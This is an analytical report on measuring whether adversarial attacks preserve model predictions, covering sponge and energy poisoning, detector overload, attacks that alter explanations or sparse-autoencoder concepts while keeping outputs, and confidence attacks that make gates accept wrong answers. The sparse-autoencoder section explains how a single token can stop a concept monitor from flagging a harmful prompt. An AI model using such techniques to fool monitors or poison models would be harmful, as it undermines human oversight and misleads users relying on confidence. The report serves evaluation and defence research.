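In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that recognise human activities from motion sensors, and measured test accuracy, energy and delay. Accuracy fell significantly when they poisoned 10% of the training data and rose again as they poisoned more. They take the recovery as a sign that the attack meets its goal of preserving accuracy, but it does not show that the model returned to its earlier predictions.

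The table gives the range of agreement that each pair of accuracies permits, assuming both were measured on the same test images. For the backdoor, it compares ordinary and triggered images on the same poisoned model.

| Attack | Model attacked | Measure reported | Figure | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples, Shumailov and colleagues | Language and image models | Neither | None | Undefined |
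| SpikeAttack, as cited by Raptis and Stratigopoulos | Spiking image classifiers | Agreement | Above about 95% | As reported |
| Sparsity attack, rerun in *Energy-Latency Attacks* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.49% → 80.24% | 74.7–85.8% |
| Same | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy | 72.90% → 70.66% | 43.6–97.8% |
| Same | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.35% → 21.39% | 15.7–27.0% |
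| Sponge poisoning, rerun in *Energy-Latency Attacks* | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy | 72.90% → 72.70% | 45.6–99.8% |
| Energy backdoor, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.36% → 92.64% | 87.0–98.3% |
| Same | MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy | 69.39% → 60.66% | 30.1–91.3% |
| Sponge poisoning, Hasan and colleagues | Activity recognition from motion sensors | Accuracy | Fell at 10% poisoning, then rose | Not calculable |

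On Tiny ImageNet, the sparsity attack lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by only 2.2 points, but more than half of the predictions could have changed. On CIFAR-10, the possible share of changed predictions falls in a much narrower range because the model makes few errors before the attack.

### Why the papers chose these measures

The survey's list of 16 evaluation metrics confirms that agreement is not generally reported. None of them is the share of unchanged predictions, and the survey defines one, "model integrity", as the accuracy of predictions under attack. Several metrics compare the attacked input with its clean version, but only for delay, energy or the number of computing steps. Researchers who used these metrics already had the clean inputs needed to measure agreement, so they could have reported it with almost no extra work.

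Some of the choices follow from the attacker's goal. According to the survey, stealth is not a major concern in a denial-of-service attack, while an attack that drains energy slowly has to avoid detection for a long time. In this literature, "stealth" can mean that the altered image looks natural, that the predictions remain accurate, or that energy use on ordinary inputs stays normal. The survey calls sponge poisoning less stealthy because it raises energy use on every input, even though it barely affects accuracy.

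According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, some comparisons leave out accuracy because sponge examples and uniform images are mostly noise or blank and therefore have no true label.

Hasan and colleagues say that an attacker who poisons a model wants it to pass functional validation. A company that outsources training may have a labelled test set but no honestly trained copy of the model, so it can check accuracy but not agreement. The convention that Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe fits best when an attacker starts from a particular clean input and wants its predicted class to stay the same, as in their study and, by their account, in SpikeAttack.

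### The same prediction for a set of boxes

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, instead of a single class. Detectors first propose many overlapping boxes and then discard duplicates, and this second step takes longer when there are more proposals. Phantom Sponges (2023), an attack by Shapira and colleagues, fills the list with false detections. Overload (2023) adds them mainly in parts of the image that contain few objects, where they are less likely to overlap and be discarded.

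To measure agreement, a researcher must pair each clean box with at most one attacked box of the same class and decide how closely the two must coincide. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67, which counts as the same detection at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

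Suppose a detector finds four objects in a clean street photograph. After an attack it returns 64 boxes. Four of them correspond to the original objects, with overlaps of 0.95, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.55, and the other 60 are false.

| Definition of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of clean boxes found again, overlap of at least 0.5 | 100% |
| Share of clean boxes found again, overlap of at least 0.75 | 50% |
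| Share of clean boxes found again, overlap of at least 0.9 | 25% |
| Share of attacked boxes that match a clean box, overlap of at least 0.5 | 6% |
| Whole list unchanged | 0% |

The first definition is suitable for checking whether a car still detects the pedestrians it would have detected without the attack. It does not count the 60 false boxes, which could make the car brake unnecessarily. An attack that works by adding detections to the final list can score 100% under the first definition but always scores zero under the last. Any figure for detectors therefore needs to include its definition, along with the confidence score below which the detector drops a box.

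The rule that accuracy cannot change by more than the share of changed predictions also does not hold when agreement and accuracy are judged by overlap thresholds. Suppose the true box runs horizontally from 0 to 100 pixels, the clean box from 20 to 120, and the attacked box from 40 to 140, all at the same height. The clean box overlaps the true box by 0.67, and the attacked box overlaps the clean box by 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.5 the clean box is correct and the attacked box agrees with it. But the attacked box overlaps the true box by only 60/140, or 0.43, so it counts as an error. If this happened to every box, agreement would be 100% and accuracy would fall from 100% to zero.

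A stricter threshold for agreement limits the damage, because

overlap(attacked, true) ≥ overlap(attacked, clean) + overlap(clean, true) − 1

If agreement requires an overlap of 0.9, any preserved box that overlapped the true box by at least 0.6 before the attack still overlaps it by at least 0.5 afterwards, so only boxes that were barely correct before the attack can become errors without lowering agreement.

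### The same prediction for free text

The simplest rule for text is exact match, which requires the attacked answer to equal the clean one character for character. The inequality between agreement and accuracy still holds under this rule, provided that identical answers always receive the same mark. An attack on confidence, discussed later in the report, passes even this test. But the rule counts "Barcelona" and "The answer is Barcelona" as different, and it doesn't suit attacks that work by lengthening the output. If such an attack lengthens 90% of translations, exact agreement is at most 10%.

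Some of these attacks also push the output away from its original wording. The survey describes NMTSloth (2022), an attack on translation systems, as delaying the end-of-sentence marker and making the words the model would otherwise choose less likely. A fairer test for a translation system might check separately whether the output keeps the original meaning and whether the added text contradicts it.

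Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Slowdown attacks on them, such as OverThink (2025), try to lengthen those steps while leaving a usable answer. A successful attack could therefore keep agreement on the final answer high even though agreement on the whole output would be close to zero. Extracting the final answer works well for multiple-choice questions and numbers, but less well for a paragraph of advice. In that case, researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

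The judge's errors then become part of the figure. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the pairs that really do match and wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't. If A is the true agreement,

measured agreement = 0.95A + 0.10(1 − A)

True agreement of 98% would appear as 93.3%, and 80% as 78%. An attack that changed no meanings would score only 95%. The score also depends on the judge's instructions. If an attacked answer is correct but includes an irrelevant digression, a judge may accept it when asked whether it still answers the question, but reject it when asked whether the two texts have the same content.

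A judge that tolerates small differences can also break the inequality, as overlap thresholds do. With a tolerance of 5%, an answer of 104 is close enough to a true value of 100, and 108 is close enough to 104, but 108 is too far from 100.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same clean prompt can differ. A researcher can measure this by running the clean prompts twice. If the two clean runs agree on 92% of answers and the clean and attacked runs agree on 90%, most of the 10% disagreement would have occurred without the attack.

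## Attacks on explanations that must keep the predicted class

Some systems return a feature attribution with each prediction, which scores how much each part of the input mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as dividing the credit for one prediction among the input's features. In a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map. If the bird app answers "robin", the heat map might be brightest on the red breast.

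The simplest method asks how strongly the score S of the predicted class would respond to a tiny change in each pixel:

importance of pixel j = |∂S/∂xⱼ| / (sum of the same quantity over all pixels)

The heat map calculation starts from the predicted class. If an attack changes the prediction from "robin" to "sparrow", the new heat map should be expected to look different because it explains a different answer. An attack reveals a weakness in the explanation only if the prediction stays the same.

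Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a pathology image that a model classifies as malignant. A doctor might use the heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the model still classifies a slightly altered image as malignant but the heat map highlights another area, the doctor may take the sample from the wrong place.

### How the explanation can change without the prediction

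Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's aim as a constrained search. With I for the attribution and D for a measure of how far two attributions differ, the attacker looks for the x′ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x′))

subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j, and f(x′) = f(x)

The last condition is agreement for a single input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, impose a stricter condition. The network's whole output must stay nearly constant, including the probabilities of the classes it did not predict, and the explanation must match a map that the attacker has picked. In one of their examples, a photograph of a dog receives the heat map of a cat.

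A function that returns the larger of its two inputs shows how this is possible. At inputs of 1.00 and 0.99, the output is 1.00 and the gradient attributes it entirely to the first input. At 0.99 and 1.00, the output is still 1.00, but the gradient attributes it entirely to the second. The function has a kink where the two inputs are equal, and many image networks consist of a great many flat pieces joined at similar kinks. Crossing a kink barely affects the output but can abruptly change the gradient.

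Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gradient's direction can change between two inputs that give the same output in a smoothed network. The change is at most the largest curvature of the surface of equal output, multiplied by the distance travelled along that surface. The theorem assumes that the output stays exactly constant, but *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theory to small changes in output, which is closer to what attacks achieve in practice.

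### Preservation as a condition, a penalty or an outcome

Ghorbani and colleagues require the attack to keep the original predicted class. Their search produces a candidate image at each of 300 steps, then returns the one with the most altered explanation among those that meet this requirement.

Dombrowski and colleagues use a penalty instead. Writing h for the explanation and g for the network's full output, they minimise

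‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The weight γ sets how heavily a change in output is penalized. The search can still accept some change if it brings a closer match to the target map, so the penalty does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Like the per-input attack on spiking networks, this attack protects wrong predictions as well as right ones.

When an attack only penalizes changes to the model's output, researchers still have to measure agreement with the clean prediction afterwards. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, and no photograph changed class. Agreement for each method was 100 out of 100, with a 95% Wilson interval of 96.3% to 100%. They needed to check this because they had searched for the altered images using a smoothed version of the network and then tested them on the original.

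They also report that the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. If the output moves by a distance r, the gap between the top two classes can shrink by at most √2 × r. For a typical image in their test, the class could have changed only if that gap was within about 0.0014. The median does not rule out much larger changes on a few images.

Other researchers impose neither a condition nor a penalty, and rely on the design of the attack to keep the prediction unchanged. Since nothing enforces this, the claim that the model still behaves normally depends entirely on how well they measure whether its predictions changed.

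### Which inputs remain in the figure

When keeping the predicted class is a hard condition, agreement with the clean prediction is 100% on the retained inputs by construction, even for a very weak attack. The informative figure is the share of all attempted inputs for which the search found an image with the same predicted class but a substantially different explanation.

Suppose researchers attack the heat maps of 200 bird photographs, with these results:

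| Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Class kept, heat map substantially changed | 120 |
| Class kept, heat map barely changed | 30 |
| Class changed | 50 |

Agreement is 75% (150/200), and the attack succeeds on 60% of the photographs (120/200). If the researchers discard the 50 photographs whose predicted class changed, agreement rises to 100% and the success rate to 80% (120/150), although the attack is the same.

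A partial exclusion is harder to spot. If they discard only 40 of the 50 photographs that changed class, perhaps as runs that went wrong early, agreement is 150/160, or about 94%, which looks like an ordinary measurement. A reader who knows that they attempted 200 photographs can work out that overall agreement lies between 75%, if all 40 discarded photographs changed class, and 95%, if none did. Without the number attempted, the reader can't put a useful limit on overall agreement.

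Excluding photographs can also lower agreement. If the researchers instead drop the 30 photographs whose heat maps barely changed, on the grounds that the attack failed on them, agreement falls to 120/170, or 71%.

The search by Ghorbani and colleagues is unlikely to fail outright, because a candidate image from one of the first few steps will often keep its class. When the class is hard to preserve, the search returns an image whose explanation has changed less. Requiring the class to stay the same therefore reduces the average change in explanation.

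Before the attack, they had also limited the sample to 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Agreement and accuracy under attack are therefore both 100% on the images that the search returns. The results do not cover explanations of wrong predictions, which a developer looking for the cause of an error would particularly want to trust.

### Confidence as a finer measure than the class

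*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) measures how well an attack preserves the prediction by how much the model's confidence in its original class changes. The attack needs only the model's predictions and explanations. It takes an image from the class the model ranks second and faintly blends that image's most important pixels into the original. The procedure neither checks for nor penalises a change of class.

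They tested the pre-trained image classifiers ResNet-18 and ViT-B16 on ImageNet with three attribution methods, and compared the attack with random noise. The table shows results for one of these methods, DeepLIFT SHAP. The change in explanation is the sum of the absolute differences in scores divided by the total of the original scores, so it can exceed 100%. "Strength" is the weight of the blended pixels or noise, and "share" is the proportion of positively scored features that the attack copies, or the matching setting for the noise.

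| Model | Perturbation | Strength, share | Change in explanation | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Attack | 0.03, 10% | 37.6% | 1.06 points |
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 0.03, 10% | 35.4% | 0.43 points |
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 0.09, 5% | 50.4% | 1.04 points |
| ViT-B16 | Attack | 0.03, 10% | 71.9% | 1.08 points |
| ViT-B16 | Noise | 0.03, 10% | 31.5% | 0.18 points |
| ViT-B16 | Noise | 0.09, 20% | 85.6% | 1.08 points |

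Pesce and colleagues compare the attack with noise of the same strength. In these rows, the attack alters explanations more than the noise does, but it also lowers confidence more. When the noise is strong enough to lower confidence by the same amount as the attack, it alters the explanation more than the attack does on both models. This weakens the case that the attack is especially good at changing the explanation independently of the prediction, though the attack could still be useful because stronger noise may be easier to see.

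The claim in the abstract is "dramatically different explanations without changing the predictive probabilities". In the results, the average change in confidence is mostly below 5 points and exceeds 10 only at high strengths. The largest value for DeepLIFT SHAP is 16.8 points, on ResNet-18.

Confidence can change while the predicted class stays the same, but the average change in confidence does not directly measure agreement. A class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class, so an image with at least 60% clean confidence can change class only if that confidence falls by at least 10 points. If the average change is 1.06 points, at most 10.6% of images can have changed by that much. If all the images start above 60%, agreement would therefore be at least 89.4%.

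Less certain predictions have no such guarantee. If "robin" has 45% and "sparrow" 44%, a shift of one point from the first to the second is enough to change the predicted class. The attack adds features of the runner-up class, so it probably pushes in that direction. The share of images that kept their class would be a useful addition to the average.

### An explanation of a language model's internal state

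Li, Srinivas and colleagues attacked a different kind of explanation, one produced by a sparse autoencoder, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers label many of these features with concepts, and a monitor could read the active ones to see what the model is processing.

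Li and colleagues changed or added one token (a word or piece of a word) in each prompt. They tested three open models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, on four sets of short texts. When they tried to make the concepts as different as possible, only about 20–30% of the originally active features remained active. When they tried to match the concepts of an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text.

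The search had no condition or penalty to preserve the model's output, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often it stayed the same. They relied on two indirect checks. First, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to detect one broad property in each set of texts, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review positive. They ran each probe on 600 altered texts. The share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

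Every text in this test had the property, so the rise in misses equals the drop in the probe's accuracy. That rise may understate the number of new misses, because some earlier misses may have been corrected. The probes test only for a broad topic, and a model can still identify a news headline as being about business while getting the company wrong.

For the second check, Li and colleagues read the model's summaries of the original and altered texts. The summaries sometimes differed, "perhaps due to randomness", but rarely reflected the inserted token. Summarizing each original text twice would have shown how much of the difference was random. Together, the checks make it plausible that the attack left the model's broad understanding intact, which is a weaker result than showing that its outputs agree.

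### Keeping the explanation and changing the prediction

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, describe an attack that aims to change the predicted class instead of keeping it. The attack, TSEF, pushes a classifier of recordings such as electrocardiograms towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the explanation on a plausible stretch of the recording. They attacked only recordings that the classifier had got right, and counted a success when the prediction became the chosen class. Agreement with the clean prediction is therefore at most one minus the success rate, and is lower if some predictions moved to a third class.

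The explanation score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the explanation ranks the time steps of a reference explanation above the rest. The table gives results for one explanation method, TIMEX++. LowVar is a synthetic dataset, and PGD is a standard attack that tries only to change the prediction.

| Dataset | Perturbation | Success rate | Agreement at most | Match with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
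| LowVar | TSEF | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.845 |
| LowVar | PGD | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.258 |
| LowVar | Random changes | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.786 |
| Electrocardiograms | TSEF | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.713 |
| Epilepsy | TSEF | 19.9% | 80.1% | 0.912 |

On LowVar, TSEF changes predictions as often as PGD, but its explanations match the reference far better. They match it even better than the explanations of randomly altered recordings, most of which presumably keep their original prediction. This is possible because, where a dataset's creators marked the time steps that determine the class, Wang, Liu and colleagues use those marks as the reference. For Epilepsy, they instead use the top 10% of time steps in the explanation of the clean recording.

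The marked time steps correspond to the true label, and the clean explanation corresponds to the clean prediction. Agreement with the marked time steps shows that an explanation looks correct, and an attack can increase it by correcting a poor explanation. Only agreement with the clean explanation directly measures whether the explanation has changed, which is what an auditor with a record of earlier explanations would notice.

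The Epilepsy row has the same selection problem. The average explanation match is very good, but only 19.9% of recordings reached the chosen class, so TSEF achieved both on at most 19.9% of them. The separate averages for the prediction and the explanation do not show the actual share.

### What an auditor who trusts stable explanations would see

Wang, Liu and colleagues are concerned about auditors who trust a prediction as long as its explanation resembles an earlier reference, and who treat any change in the explanation as a warning. Under a TSEF attack, the monitor would highlight the same part of the heartbeat as before, so such an auditor would accept a wrong diagnosis. Comparing the predicted class with the prediction on the clean recording would expose the attack, but the auditor never sees the clean recording because TSEF alters it first. The attack is limited in practice because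 the attacker needs full access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

If the auditor has a heat map of the clean photograph, the image attacks would set off the alarm even though the model's decision had not changed. Without it, the auditor would see a familiar class with odd evidence for it, and might reject a sound model or, like the doctor choosing where to take a biopsy, act on the false evidence.

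Drift is also a poor sign of an attack, because explanations change without one. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes adding random noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. An auditor should also expect heat maps from two different methods to differ. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

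For a sparse autoencoder, knowing which features changed is more informative than knowing the size of the drift. Li and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym removed about 30% of the original active features, but never activated or deactivated the individual features they were tracking. Their attacks deactivated about 90% of the features they targeted. A monitor that checks for a few particular concepts would therefore raise few false alarms over harmless rewording, but an attacker could often stop it from detecting those concepts. If the prompt is a harmful instruction, the monitor may report harmless concepts while the model still detects the harm.

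An auditor can recover some altered heat maps by recalculating them on a smoothed copy of the network. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this restored the original explanation for every method they tested, and that the smoothed explanations were harder to manipulate even when the attacker targeted them directly. The original network still makes the predictions, so agreement with the clean prediction stays the same.

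## An attack on confidence that keeps every answer identical

People use a model's confidence, as well as its explanations, to decide whether to trust a prediction, and confidence is easier to check automatically. A system with a confidence gate accepts an answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers, for example by passing the question to a person. An attack that changes the confidence but not the answer can change which answers the system uses, without affecting agreement or accuracy under attack.

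### How a gate can fail while the answers stay the same

Suppose the bird app shows its answer only when its confidence is at least 70%, and sends all other photographs to an expert. It names the bird correctly in five of eight photographs. An attack then changes its confidence in every name without changing any of the names.

| Photograph | Name given | Clean confidence | Confidence under attack |
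|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 65% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 85% | 75% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 55% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 45% |
| 6 | wrong | 75% | 90% |
| 7 | wrong | 50% | 85% |
| 8 | wrong | 40% | 72% |

On the clean photographs, the gate accepts the answers for photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four of the five are right. Under attack it accepts the answers for 3, 6, 7 and 8, and only one of the four is right. Agreement is 100% and the accuracy of all eight answers stays at 62.5%, but accuracy among accepted answers falls from 80% to 25%, so the app would now be more accurate without the gate.

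AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The five right and three wrong names form 15 pairs. Before the attack, the right name has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so AUROC is 0.93. Under attack, this is true of only one pair, so AUROC is 0.07. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and a lower value means wrong answers tend to receive more confidence than right ones.

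AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every confidence in the table fell by 30 points, AUROC would still be 0.93, but the gate would accept nothing.

### The first attacks on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the confidence of image classifiers without changing the predicted classes. They claim to be the first to do so for all the most common methods of estimating confidence, and acknowledge a similar earlier attack on one special family of models. Their attack lowers confidence when the clean prediction is right and raises it when the prediction is wrong. If altering the image changes the predicted class, the attack halves the size of the alteration and tries again, up to 15 times. If the class still changes, it leaves the original image unaltered. Agreement with the clean prediction is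 therefore 100% for any network that always gives the same output for the same image.

The attacker preserves the predictions to avoid suspicion. One possible target is a lender that approves applicants when its model is confident that they will repay. The lender might watch for a fall in the model's accuracy, but this attack doesn't cause one.

EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, kept its accuracy of 77.67% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at every attack strength. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage to the ranking by the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every share of the images that a gate might accept. This average rose from 6.9% to 30.1% under the strongest attack by someone who could see only the predicted labels. Accepting images at random would give 22.3%.

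They also attacked SelectiveNet, a design with a built-in gate. One version, for CIFAR-10, classified 93.54% of images correctly and accepted 77.8% of all images. The attack raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%. Accepted errors then made up 6.45% of all images (8.29% of 77.8%), and the network was wrong on 6.46%, so the gate was accepting practically every wrong answer, which is close to the most damage an attack could do at that acceptance rate.

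Accuracy changed by up to 0.14 points for networks that estimate confidence by averaging several randomised runs, which means that some predictions changed. Randomness in the runs probably explains this.

An attacker who wants to reverse the ranking has to know or guess which predictions are right. Simpler attacks raise every confidence or lower every confidence, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls these over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested both kinds, along with attacks that maximise or randomise the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, all without changing the predicted labels. A defence that keeps predictions accurate can still leave their confidence open to manipulation, as *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024)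 points out.

### Requiring the whole answer to match

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended the attack from a single class label to a complete written answer. They tested four vision-language models that answer questions about pictures: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The questions came from three benchmarks: GQA, VQAv2 and the yes-or-no benchmark POPE. For each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they selected 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

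They attacked seven confidence readouts, or ways of obtaining a confidence score from the model:

- One uses the probability the model gives to the words of its answer.
- Two, P(IK) and SAPLMA, are probes that predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.
- Two more, CCPS and a variant of it, measure how stable the answer is when that activity is slightly disturbed.
- FULL combines the individual readouts.
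- COUPLED is a probe that reads only the internal directions most closely tied to the choice of answer.

The attacker had full access to the model but could alter only the picture, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The models always chose the most probable next token, which removed random variation between runs. After each attack, Khanmohammadi and colleagues saved the altered picture, generated the answer again and required it to be byte-identical to the clean answer.

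In the main attack, 11,959 of the 12,000 items (99.7%) met this requirement. The lowest rate was 98.7%, for Molmo2 on VQAv2, while all 4,000 POPE items passed. The researchers excluded the 41 items that failed, so agreement on the rest is 100% by construction. These exclusions can't explain the results. The 13 items excluded for Molmo2 on VQAv2 appear in at most 2.6% of the pairs of right and wrong answers, so restoring them could raise AUROC by at most 0.026, even if every restored pair were in the correct order.

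If the search found no answer-preserving change that moved an item's score in the harmful direction, the item stayed in the pool with its clean image and score. Keeping such items makes the attack look weaker than dropping them would. This happened for 328 of 120,000 final images when each token only had to remain the most probable one. Under a stricter rule, which required each token to beat its closest rival by a fixed margin, 39.1% of cases kept their clean scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that leaving out those cases lowers the median attacked AUROC by a further 0.138. That drop can't apply to their headline medians, which are all already below 0.09, so it presumably describes a weaker version of the attack.

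A language model judged whether each answer was right, and its judgements matched human ones on 99% of a sample of 300. Accuracy is 50% in each full pool. The attack does not change accuracy on the retained items, because their answers stay identical and so are marked the same way.

### How far the ranking reversed

The table gives the range of AUROC across the three benchmarks. The columns for clean pictures and for an attacker who knows which answers are right show the median of the seven readouts. The last column shows P(IK) and SAPLMA separately.

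| Model | Clean | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.26–0.39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.34–0.46 |

An attacker who knew the right answers reversed the ranking almost completely. AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of readout, model and benchmark. The exception was COUPLED for Molmo2 on POPE, where AUROC was 0.520 and the interval, 0.483 to 0.557, included chance.

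Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain the exception by dividing the pairs of right and wrong answers into those that share the same text and those that do not. With yes-or-no questions, about half the pairs share an answer, such as a correct "yes" and an incorrect "yes". AUROC is the average over both groups, weighted by their size:

0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.520

The attack could barely change COUPLED's scores for this model and benchmark, so many pairs with the same answer kept their order. But COUPLED was already a weak readout, with a clean AUROC of 0.671.

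A realistic attacker seldom knows which answers are right, but can treat high clean confidence as a sign of a right answer, then lower the high scores and raise the low ones. A more informative readout therefore gives the attacker better guidance. For InternVL on GQA, the attack reduced the AUROC of P(IK) from 0.81 to 0.29, while exactly reversing the ranking would give 0.19. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this version of the attack only on the two readouts for which they had separate clean data to set the threshold between high and low confidence.

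Longer answers are harder to keep identical byte for byte. The researchers also tested answers with median lengths of about 25 to 97 tokens. They prompted three of the models to reason at length and used Molmo2's naturally longer answers. Only about 3% of the attack's steps preserved the whole answer. The readout based on word probabilities still fell below 0.5 for all four models, though its clean values were only 0.52 to 0.63. Both probes fell below 0.5 on Gemma and Molmo2 but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

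### The same answer from a different distribution

When a model always picks the most probable next token, its answer stays the same as long as the same token ranks first at every position. The probabilities can still change, as they can with class labels. For example, the probability of "yes" could fall from 80% on the clean picture to 51% on the attacked one, and the model would still answer "yes".

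To check how much of the effect depended on this freedom, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited how far the whole distribution could move. They measured the movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) and q(t) are the clean and attacked probabilities of token t, and the sum covers every token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, moving "yes" from 80% to 51% gives

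0.80 × ln(0.80/0.51) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.49) ≈ 0.18 nats

The unrestricted attack moved the distribution by up to 2.6 nats. The researchers repeated it with limits of 0.2 and 0.05 nats at every position in the answer, on 100 to 150 questions for each model and benchmark. They report how much of the original fall in AUROC remained. For InternVL on GQA, SAPLMA's AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.017 without a limit and to 0.430 with the 0.2-nat limit, so (0.810 − 0.430) / (0.810 − 0.017), or 48%, of the fall remained.

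| Model | Effect remaining at 0.2 nats | Effect remaining at 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 48–59% | 16–30% |
| Molmo2-4B | 44–54% | 22–26% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49–59% | 21–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83–93% | 69–79% |
| Mean of all 12 combinations | 62% | 36% |

SAPLMA's AUROC was still below 0.5 in all 12 combinations at 0.2 nats, but in only four at 0.05 nats, three of them on Gemma.

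A limit of 0.2 nats is fairly loose, as the example of "yes" falling to 51% shows. For InternVL, Molmo2 and LLaVA, the limit is 22 to 68 times the divergence caused by harmless random changes of one brightness step. Answers sampled from these models' distributions differed noticeably from clean ones. Part of the 53% that remains on average for these three models could therefore still depend on changes in the output distribution.

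Gemma is only one model, but its results are stronger evidence that confidence can change while the answers stay the same. Its output is so sensitive that even harmless one-step changes move it by 0.11 nats. Under the 0.2-nat limit, its randomly drawn answers differed from clean ones no more than two sets of clean answers differ from each other, yet most of the effect on confidence remained. This is possible because SAPLMA reads the model's internal activity, which can change without much effect on the next token.

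The difference between the two kinds of agreement matters if a system samples its tokens at random. In the yes-or-no example, two clean runs would agree 68% of the time, and a clean run and an attacked run would agree about 51% of the time. An attack can therefore have 100% agreement when the model always picks the most probable token and still change many answers in a deployed system that samples.

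### What happened to the accepted answers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then tested a gate that uses the FULL readout. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures and kept that threshold under attack. They first tested the gate on pictures from the attack on word probabilities, to see whether that attack would also damage the gate. For InternVL on POPE, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182, although the model gave the same answers as on the clean pictures.

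The published figures indicate that the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% mainly because the gate accepted many more wrong answers. On clean pictures, it accepted 50 of the 500 wrong answers, so it must have accepted about 145 of the 500 right ones to reach 74.4%. The attack turned 84.8% of the wrong answers from deferred to accepted. This raised the number of accepted wrong answers to between about 430 and 475, depending on whether the percentage refers to the wrong answers that the gate had deferred or to all of them. An accuracy of 18.2% then implies that the gate accepted only about 95 to 105 right answers, down from about 145.

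The balanced pool makes these accuracies look much lower than they would be in normal use. InternVL is normally right on 89.5% of POPE questions, so wrong answers are almost five times as common in the pool as in the benchmark. To correct for this, let π be the model's normal accuracy, r the share of right answers that the gate accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

accuracy among accepted answers = πr / (πr + (1 − π)w)

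In the balanced pool, π is 0.5. Using the normal accuracy instead gives the right-hand column for InternVL on POPE.

| System | Balanced pool | Normal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| Gate, clean pictures | 74.4% | 96.1% |
| Gate, attack on word probabilities | 18.2% | 65.4% |
| Gate, attack on the gate itself | 8.1% | 42.8% |

At the normal error rate, the attack on word probabilities lowers accuracy among accepted answers by 31 points instead of 56. Their error rate still rises from 3.9% to 34.6%, whereas without the gate the error rate would be only 10.5%.

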